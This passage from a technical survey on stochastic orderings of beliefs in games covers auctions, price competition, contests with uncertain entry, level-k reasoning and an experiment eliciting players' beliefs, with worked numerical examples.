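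If the opponents differ, likelihood-ratio improvements in beliefs about each one may not carry over to the strongest of them. Suppose there are two independent opponents, each weak, medium or strong. The probabilities for the first move from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which is a likelihood-ratio improvement, while the second remains weak or strong with equal probability. The probabilities for the stronger of the two then move from (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The ratios of new to old are 0.33, 2 and 1.17, so likelihood-ratio dominance fails because the last ratio is lower than the second. Reverse-hazard-rate dominance carries over. The probability that every opponent is at or below t is the product of the individual probabilities, so the ratio of new to old is a product of ratios that never fall as t rises. A first-price bidder needs this ordering, because if the bids of several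 independent rivals each rise in it, the bidder's best bid does not fall.

### The total

An alliance's strength may depend on the sum of its members' contributions. The sum is nondecreasing in each contribution, so if the joint belief about contributions rises in FOSD, the belief about the sum does too.

Likelihood-ratio dominance, unlike first-order dominance, can be lost when independent opponents' divisions are added together. Suppose one opponent moves from sending no divisions to sending 1, while another independently sends 0 or 2 with equal probability. The total was equally likely to be 0 or 2, and is now equally likely to be 1 or 3. A player who learns that the total is 1 or 2 would have concluded 2 before the change, but concludes 1 after it. This can reverse a decision to defend. If defending loses 3 when the total is 0 or 1, gains 4 when it is 2, and gains 1 when it is 3, the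 payoff has single crossing, but its expected value falls from 0.5 to −1.

The ordering fails because the second opponent's distribution has a gap at 1. If that opponent instead sends 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the total moves from (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0) to (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which is a likelihood-ratio improvement. In general, the ordering carries over to the total if the unchanged opponent's distribution is log-concave. Given the first opponent's action, the total is the second's action shifted up by that amount, and upward shifts of a log-concave distribution have the MLRP. The composition identity used earlier to get from beliefs about types to beliefs about actions then gives the result. *The preservation of likelihood ratio ordering under convolution* is about this problem.

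Yes-or-no choices are always log-concave, and so are sums of independent log-concave variables. So if several opponents decide independently whether to attack, raising any one opponent's probability of attacking raises the number of attackers in the likelihood-ratio order.

### Beliefs that rise with one's own type

Players' types are often related. A firm with high costs may infer that its rivals pay high prices for the same materials. Types are affiliated if their joint density f satisfies

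f(z ∨ z′)f(z ∧ z′) ≥ f(z)f(z′) for all combinations z and z′,

where the combinations now include the player's own type. This is the lattice inequality applied to a single density, so affiliated types are those whose joint distribution likelihood-ratio dominates itself. Affiliation arises, for example, when each type is an independent signal of a common state and the signals have the MLRP.

To see what a player infers, let z combine the player's own lower type t with opponents' types x, and let z′ combine the higher type t′ with opponents' types y. The inequality becomes

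f(t′, x ∨ y)f(t, x ∧ y) ≥ f(t, x)f(t′, y).

Dividing both sides by the probabilities of t and t′ turns the joint probabilities into conditional beliefs and gives the lattice inequality between the beliefs of types t and t′. So under affiliation, a higher type's belief about all the opponents jointly is higher in the likelihood-ratio order.

For two players the converse also holds. Dümbgen and Mösching prove the equivalence without assuming densities. Affiliation is symmetric between the players, so if one player's beliefs rise in the likelihood-ratio order with their own type, the other's do too. FOSD has no such symmetry. Suppose player 1 is equally likely to have a low or a high type, and that type determines which belief player 1 holds about player 2:

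| Player 1's beliefs (low type, high type) | Player 2 weak | Player 2 middling | Player 2 strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| A, B | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The last three columns give the probability that each type of player 2 assigns to player 1 having the high type. In both rows, player 1's beliefs rise in FOSD. In the second row, player 2's do not, because a middling player 2 thinks player 1 is less likely to have the high type than a weak player 2 does.

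### Which payoffs need affiliation

When payoffs have increasing differences, beliefs that rise in FOSD with the player's own type are enough for any number of opponents, as in Van Zandt and Vives's theorem, because the incremental gain is a nondecreasing function of all the opponents' types.

The result for single crossing does not extend so easily. Reny and Zamir (2004), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, give an example with three bidders whose signals about the object are affiliated. Bidder 1's signal is informative about bidder 3's but not about bidder 2's. Raising bidder 1's bid from 5 to 6 changes the payoff as follows:

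| | Bidder 3's signal low | Bidder 3's signal high |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2's signal low | −1 | −4 |
| Bidder 2's signal high | 2 | 3 |

As either rival's signal rises, the gain changes sign at most once, from negative to positive. If bidder 1's own signal is low, all four cells are equally likely and the expected gain is 0. If it is high, bidder 3's signal is high with probability 2/3 and the expected gain is −1/6. Bidder 1's belief is then higher in the likelihood-ratio order, yet the higher bid is worse. The extra probability that bidder 3's signal is high lowers the expected gain when bidder 2's signal is low by more than it raises it when bidder 2's signal is high.

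Athey avoids this problem in *Monotone Comparative Statics under Uncertainty* by assuming that payoffs are log-supermodular in actions and types. Proposition 1 of that paper shows that when opponents' strategies rise with their types, a player's best action rises with the player's own type for every such payoff if and only if the types are affiliated.

Price competition with private costs is the main example. A firm with unit cost c that charges p earns (p − c) times its sales. The margin p − c is log-supermodular in price and cost, because a price rise increases a thin margin by a larger proportion than a wide one. Sales are log-supermodular in the firms' prices if a price rise reduces them by a smaller proportion when rivals charge more. If higher-cost rivals charge more and costs are affiliated, then expected sales are log-supermodular in the firm's price and cost, by the composition identity.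 Expected profit is the product of the margin and expected sales, so it is also log-supermodular, and the firm's best price rises with its cost.

FOSD would not be enough here. Suppose a firm can charge 74 or 100, and its rival's price is low, middle or high:

| Rival's price | Sales at 74 | Sales at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 10 | 5 |
| High | 10 | 10 |

If the firm's cost is 0, it assigns probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to the rival's low, middle and high prices. If its cost is 5, it holds belief A, which first-order stochastically dominates the first belief. With a cost of 0, the firm expects to earn 296 by charging 74 and 300 by charging 100. With a cost of 5, it expects 483 from charging 74 and 475 from charging 100, so it charges less when its cost is higher. This happens because the firm sells only when the rival's price is at least middle, and given that, it thinks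 a high price is less likely when its own cost is 5 (43%) than when it is 0 (50%). If its belief with a cost of 5 were instead (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which likelihood-ratio dominates its belief with a cost of 0, it would expect 522.5 from charging 100 and would choose that price.

### When affiliation discourages bidding

Even affiliation does not ensure that higher types bid more in an all-pay auction, although they do when private values are independent. *All-Pay Auctions with Affiliated Values* (Chi, Murto and Välimäki, 2017) separates two effects of a high signal. A bidder who receives one expects the prize to be worth more, but also thinks strong competition is more likely, and losers still pay their bids.

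Suppose two bidders in an all-pay auction value the prize at either 2 or 3, and their values match with probability 0.7. If high-value bidders always outbid low-value ones, a low-value bidder can win only against another low-value bidder, so it is worth bidding up to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. A high-value bidder who bids 1.4 also beats only low-value rivals, who appear with probability 0.3. That bidder expects to win 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, loses 0.5 on average, and would do better by bidding nothing, so this cannot be an equilibrium. In equilibrium, both types randomise from zero upwards, and high-value bidders sometimes lose to low-value ones and make no profit on average.

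Chi and colleagues show that equilibrium bids rise with type exactly when a high-signal bidder expects to gain at least as much as a low-signal bidder from winning only against low-signal rivals. In this example, that condition holds exactly when values match with probability at most 0.6. In a first-price auction, the high-value bidder could safely bid just above 2, because losing bidders pay nothing.

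Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, give sufficient conditions for bids to rise with a bidder's signal when signals are continuous. Let v(x, y) be the expected value of the prize to a bidder with signal x whose strongest rival has signal y, and let f(y|x) be the density of that rival's signal given x. For the all-pay auction, the condition is that v(x, y)f(y|x) rises with x. For the war of attrition, the hazard rate of the rival's signal replaces the density. This condition is more demanding because affiliation makes the hazard rate fall as x rises. Both conditions require that the signals not be too strongly affiliated.

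### When equilibria rise with type

These arguments concern whether one player's best action rises with type, given the opponents' strategies. Athey proved in 2001 that an equilibrium in rising strategies exists if single crossing makes every player's best action rise with type whenever the other players' strategies do. McAdams extended the result in 2003 to multidimensional types and actions.

*On the Existence of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* (Reny 2008, the working version of a 2011 article) simplified the proof and widened its scope. Earlier proofs relied on showing that each player's set of rising best responses is convex. Reny needs only that the set can be shrunk continuously to a point. If two strategies are best responses, any strategy that follows one for some types and the other for the rest is also a best response, so one can be gradually replaced with the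 other. Reny's conditions also allow types to be ordered in different ways. In one application, firms have private information about both their costs and market demand. The demand information need not be affiliated, and an equilibrium exists in which prices rise with costs but not necessarily with that information.

Reny and Zamir show that in first-price auctions, apart from ties, single crossing can fail only between bids that both lose money on average, as in their example. A bidder who can stay out would choose neither bid. Under their assumptions on payoffs, an equilibrium in which bids rise with signals therefore still exists for any number of asymmetric bidders with affiliated signals.

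A monotone equilibrium may still be implausible. He, Sun and Xu (2026), in *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, consider a first-price auction with whole-number bids, where one bidder's value lies between 0 and 5 and the other's between 7 and 8. In one equilibrium, the first bidder always bids 5 and the second always bids 6. Neither bidder's bid falls as their value rises, but the first bidder would never do worse by bidding 0 instead of 5, and might do better.

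He and colleagues construct games that satisfy single crossing but have no rising equilibrium that survives small mistakes by the players. In one, every type of player 1 is indifferent between two actions when player 2 follows the equilibrium strategy exactly. If player 2 occasionally errs, low types of player 1 strictly prefer the higher action and high types prefer the lower one. Increasing differences between a player's action and type rule this out, provided that the components of a multidimensional action also complement one another. These conditions hold, for example, in games with affiliated types and strategic complements where the gain from a higher action rises with every player's type.

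In *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, Su and Xu (2025) use a different method that gives both existence and uniqueness. They assume that each player's payoff is sufficiently curved in their own action, and that other players' actions have a limited effect on the marginal payoff. Taking best responses then brings any two strategy profiles closer together, so doing it repeatedly leads to a single equilibrium. They also bound how far the equilibrium moves when the assumed distribution of types is slightly wrong.

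### An unknown number of rivals

A player may know what each opponent is like but not how many there are. In *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, Ryvkin and Drugov (2020) study contests between identical players in which output is effort plus luck and the highest output wins. The number of players is random, and each contestant knows only that they have been selected to compete.

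Being selected is evidence about the number of players, because a given person is more likely to be selected when there are more places. If the contest has k players with probability p(k), a contestant believes there are k players with probability proportional to k × p(k). Suppose the probabilities that the contest is cancelled, has two players or has three change from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The new distribution dominates the old one in FOSD. But a contestant, who knows that the contest was not cancelled, now puts the chance of three players at 53% instead of 60%. Ryvkin and Drugov show that likelihood-ratio dominance prevents such reversals, because multiplying both distributions by k leaves their ratio unchanged apart from a constant.

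Once the contestant's own belief has risen in FOSD, the effect on effort depends on the shape of the density of luck. As in other tournaments, extra effort matters only in a near-tie, here with the luckiest rival. The gain from extra effort is therefore the average density of luck at the luckiest rival's draw, and that draw tends to be higher when there are more rivals. More rivals therefore raise effort if the density rises throughout its range, and lower it if the density falls throughout and the contestant is sure of having at least one rival.

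Total effort depends instead on the hazard rate of luck. With a prize of 1 and an effort cost of e²/2, moving from two players to three has these effects:

| Distribution of luck | Effort per player | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on an interval of length 4 | 0.25 to 0.25 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.50 to 0.33 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Density 1/(1 + x)² for x ≥ 0 | 0.33 to 0.17 | 0.67 to 0.50 |

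The hazard rate rises in the first row, is constant in the second and falls in the third. In the third row, the heavy tail means that adding players makes it more likely that one of them will be too lucky to beat. An organiser who wants the most total effort should limit entry in that case.

If the hazard rate of luck is increasing, an FOSD increase in the number of players is enough for an organiser to predict higher total effort, without likelihood-ratio dominance. With this cost function, expected total effort is the average, over the organiser's own distribution of k, of the total effort in a contest known to have k players, and that total rises with k. A contestant's effort depends on the belief revised after selection. A likelihood-ratio increase in the original distribution guarantees that this belief rises, but an FOSD increase alone does not.

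## Beliefs about how deeply opponents reason

An opponent's type can also be the number of steps the opponent reasons ahead. In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and wants to be as close as possible to two-thirds of the average. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks 0, but 0 is a good guess only if the other players also reason all the way to 0.

Rosemarie Nagel and others developed level-k models in the 1990s to explain how people play such games. Players in these models reason only a few steps. A level-0 player picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and so on.

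In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer and co-authors introduced in 2004, a level-k player believes that opponents come from all the levels below k, in the same relative proportions as in the real population. For example, suppose players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, level-0 players guess 50 on average, and level-1 players guess 33.3. If levels 0 and 1 occur in the ratio 2 to 3, a level-2 player expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7.

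In both models, players think that nobody else reasons as deeply as they do. Their beliefs are probability distributions over ordered levels of reasoning, so both orderings apply.

### Players who mostly see their near peers

Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Illusion*, connect the two models with a single parameter. Let f(h) be the share of the population at level h. A level-k player's belief about each level h below k is proportional to

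p^(k − h) × f(h),

where p is above 0 and at most 1. At p = 1 this is the cognitive hierarchy model. As p approaches 0, almost all the probability goes to level k − 1, as in the level-k model. The motivation is that people mix mainly with others who reason about as deeply as they do. With a low p, a player rarely sees opponents from far down the scale and so gives them too little weight.

Lowering p makes the belief higher in the likelihood-ratio order. If p falls to q, dividing the new belief by the old one cancels f(h) and leaves a constant times (p/q)^h. This ratio rises with h because p/q is above 1.

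Raising k also raises the belief in this order. Going from k to k + 1 multiplies the weight on every level below k by p, so the relative odds of those levels stay the same. The only other change is that level k, which the old belief ruled out, now gets some probability. The ratio of new to old weights is constant below k and undefined at k, but the cross-product form of the condition still holds there because one side is zero.

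For a level-4 player in a population whose levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5, the beliefs are:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at p = 1 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Belief at p = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Ratio | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 2.58 |

The ratio doubles at each level because halving p makes p/q equal to 2.

A player with p = 0.5 holds the same belief that a player with p = 1 would hold in a population with mean 3. In general, the distortion has the same effect on beliefs as dividing the mean of a Poisson population by p. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning does not correct the error, because the belief approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 3, not 1.5, as k grows.

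Players with p below 1 overestimate their opponents' depth relative to the real mix of levels below their own, but not necessarily relative to the whole population, because they also leave out everyone at or above their own level, which lowers their estimates. At p = 0.5, level-2 players expect an average level of 0.75, level-3 players expect 1.41 and level-4 players expect 1.96. Only players at level 4 or above, about 7% of this population, overestimate the true average of 1.5.

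The result for k depends on the geometric form of the weights. Suppose instead that players give weight 1 to the level just below their own and 0.2 to every lower level, and that the levels are equally common. A level-2 player then believes (0.17, 0.83) about levels 0 and 1, while a level-3 player believes (0.14, 0.14, 0.71) about levels 0, 1 and 2. The ratio of the level-3 player's belief to the level-2 player's falls from 0.86 at level 0 to 0.17 at level 1, so likelihood-ratio dominance fails, although FOSD still holds. Raising k raises the belief in the likelihood-ratio order for every population exactly when the weights are log-concave in the distance between levels, a condition that geometric weights satisfy with equality.

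Ebrahimi and colleagues check the geometric form by simulating networks of 2,000 people and estimating the p that best fits what each person sees. The fit is close, but they built the networks so that links become exponentially rarer as the distance between levels grows, so the result is weak evidence about real networks.

### Does the stricter ordering make a shift smooth?

The paper says likelihood-ratio dominance is useful because it makes a shift in beliefs "smooth" and keeps the relative ordering of all types. Neither property follows from the definition, which requires only that the ratio of new to old probabilities never fall from one level to the next. The ratio may jump by any amount. When k rises by one, for instance, the ratio is constant until the top level, where it jumps because the old probability was zero.

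The order of the levels by probability can change too. In the table above, level 1 is the most likely level at p = 1 and level 3 the least likely. At p = 0.5, levels 2 and 3 tie for most likely, and level 0 is the least likely. The ratio doubles steadily because of the formula for the beliefs, and it doesn't do so in many other pairs that satisfy the ordering.

Likelihood-ratio dominance guarantees that two beliefs keep their ranking after news rules out some levels of reasoning. This guarantee is irrelevant to the model, because its players act once and learn nothing beforehand.

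### Which ordering the conclusions use

The paper's main result on behaviour is that lowering p raises total effort in games of strategic complements, so an organiser who wants more effort should let people see only their near peers. The theorem assumes that best responses rise when beliefs rise in FOSD, and the proof uses likelihood-ratio dominance only because it implies FOSD.

The proof is by induction on the level of reasoning. Level-0 players do not respond to p. Suppose that lowering p has not reduced the action of any level below k. A level-k player then expects higher actions, both because each lower level's action is at least as high as before and because the player now gives more weight to the higher of those levels. The second reason requires actions to rise with the level of reasoning, which the theorem also assumes. This is the same condition that earlier let a ranking of types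 carry over to actions.

When best responses depend only on the average action expected, as in the last step of the proof, the assumption about actions only needs to be checked at level 1. If level 1 chooses a higher action than the level-0 average, level 2 expects a higher average than level 1 did and so chooses a higher action than level 1. The same argument applies at each later level, because a higher k raises the belief in FOSD. If level 1 chooses a lower action than the level-0 average, actions fall with each level.

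In the three games below, players choose numbers from 0 to 100, level-0 choices average 50, and m is the average a player expects. Levels follow the same Poisson distribution as before.

| Best response | Level 1 | Level 2 at p = 1 | Level 2 at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + m/2 | 55 | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| 20 + m/2 | 45 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| 2m/3 (guessing game) | 33.3 | 26.7 | 25 |

All three games have strategic complements because the best response rises with m. Lowering p raises the level-2 action in the first game and lowers it in the other two. The first two games differ only by a constant, which puts the equilibrium at 60 in one and 40 in the other. So whether hiding distant opponents raises effort can depend on whether people who don't think strategically start below or above the equilibrium.

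Ebrahimi and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover the guessing game, because guesses fall as the level of reasoning rises. In their appendix on that game, they argue that raising p lowers the average guess, but their formula implies the opposite. In the Poisson population, raising p from 0.5 to 1 increases the average guess from 32.3 to 33.5. Their conclusion that a high p helps players get close to the target still holds in this example. The mean squared distance from two-thirds of the average falls from 231 to 216, because the guesses become less spread out.

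The paper also applies the theorem to crowdsourcing contests, suggesting that platforms show contestants only their nearest rivals instead of the full leaderboard. This recommendation requires that contestants work harder when they expect more effort from a rival, which is not the case in many contests, including all-pay auctions.

In some games, a player's action switches back and forth as the player's level of reasoning rises. *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2019) studies a game in which player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1 earns X if up meets left and 20 if down meets right. Player 2 earns 20 if up meets right or down meets left. All other payoffs are zero. If X is above 20, player 1 in the level-k model chooses up at levels 1 and 2, down at levels 3 and 4, and up again at levels 5 and 6.

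Suppose player 2 expects each level of player 1 to act this way and holds the Poisson-based beliefs. When p falls from 1 to 0.5, the probability that player 2 gives to "up" rises from 0.86 to 0.94 if player 2 is at level 3, but falls from 0.75 to 0.62 at level 4. In both cases, player 2's belief about player 1's level rises in the likelihood-ratio order. No ordering of beliefs about levels can determine whether the probability of "up" rises or falls here, because a higher level does not mean a higher action.

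### Beliefs that are themselves random

*Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) models mistaken beliefs as random. In a noisy belief equilibrium, players choose a best response to their beliefs, and each belief is drawn from a distribution that depends on the opponent's actual behavior. The randomness can represent errors in working out the game, noisy information about the opponent, or differences between people who play the same role. In level-k models, a player's belief instead follows from the player's own depth of reasoning and need not change when opponents behave differently.

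For an opponent with two actions, a belief is a single number, the probability of one of them. Friedman makes two main assumptions about the distribution of this number:

- If the opponent takes the action more often, the distribution of beliefs rises in FOSD, strictly at every threshold between 0 and 1.
- The median belief equals the true probability.

The first assumption ranks distributions of beliefs, whereas earlier sections ranked the beliefs themselves. FOSD is the right ordering here because, when both players have two actions, a player typically switches from one to the other at a cut-off belief. How often the player takes an action therefore depends only on the probability of a belief above the cut-off, and FOSD compares distributions by these probabilities.

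Some explanations of noisy beliefs imply likelihood-ratio dominance, the stricter ordering. Suppose a player observes a fixed number of the opponent's past choices and uses the share in which the opponent took a given action as the believed probability of that action. The number of times the action appears is binomial, so the distribution of beliefs rises in the likelihood-ratio order as the opponent becomes more likely to take the action.

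In the usual alternative, quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs but choose noisily, with better actions more likely. Friedman shows that the two models allow the same frequencies of play in any single game of the matching-pennies kind, including the up-down game above. Researchers therefore cannot tell from choices in one such game whether the noise is in beliefs or in actions.

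### What players say they believe

Friedman and Ward therefore asked people for their beliefs directly. They recruited 164 students at Columbia and Barnard to play the up-down game with six values of X, from 1 to 80. Each student kept the same role throughout. In the first stage, students only chose actions. In the second, 110 of them stated the probability that a randomly chosen first-stage opponent had taken a particular action, and then chose an action themselves. They did this five times for each value of X, with other games in between and no feedback. The payment rule gave students the best chance of a $5 prize if they reported their beliefs truthfully, whatever their attitude to risk.

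Each student gave five answers about the same game, and the gap between the highest and lowest averaged 25 percentage points for player 1s and 21 for player 2s. Learning does not explain this variation, since students got no feedback and average beliefs showed no trend. Students' choices tended to change with their stated beliefs, so the variation was not only reporting error. Among player 2s, a one-point change in belief went with a change of 0.4 to 1 point in the probability of choosing an action.

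The data fit the FOSD assumption fairly well. As X rose, the whole distribution of player 2s' beliefs shifted towards "up", and that of player 1s' beliefs shifted towards "right". Friedman and Ward counted a violation when beliefs and actual behaviour moved in opposite directions between two games. They found one violation for player 2s' beliefs. Player 2s thought "up" more likely when X was 40 than when it was 10, but player 1s chose it less often, 42% of the time instead of 51%. The test is lenient, though, because player 1s behaved so similarly in several of the games that Friedman and Ward could not tell which way their behaviour had moved.

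The assumption about the median failed for player 2s. They expected player 1s to choose up overwhelmingly when X was large and down when it was small, but the share of player 1s who chose up stayed between 31% and 51%. Player 1s' beliefs matched player 2s' behaviour much better, but their answers are harder to interpret because asking player 1s for a belief changed how they played.

Friedman and Ward suggest that a large or small X draws both players' attention to player 1's tempting action, and that player 2s stop there while player 1s go on to consider how player 2s will react, reasoning a step further. To test this, they included games in which one player has an action that is best whatever the other does. The other player should respond to that action, but a level-1 player, who expects random play, would not. They asked students who had the always-best action how likely their opponent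 was to respond correctly, as players at level 2 and above would.

Students who had been player 1 in the main games estimated on average that 56% of opponents would respond correctly, and those who had been player 2 estimated 33%. The actual share was about 78%, so both groups underestimated how often opponents reason at least two steps ahead. Players who believe that no opponent reasons at or above their own level would make the same mistake. In the model of Ebrahimi and colleagues, most players underestimate the average level even at p = 0.5.
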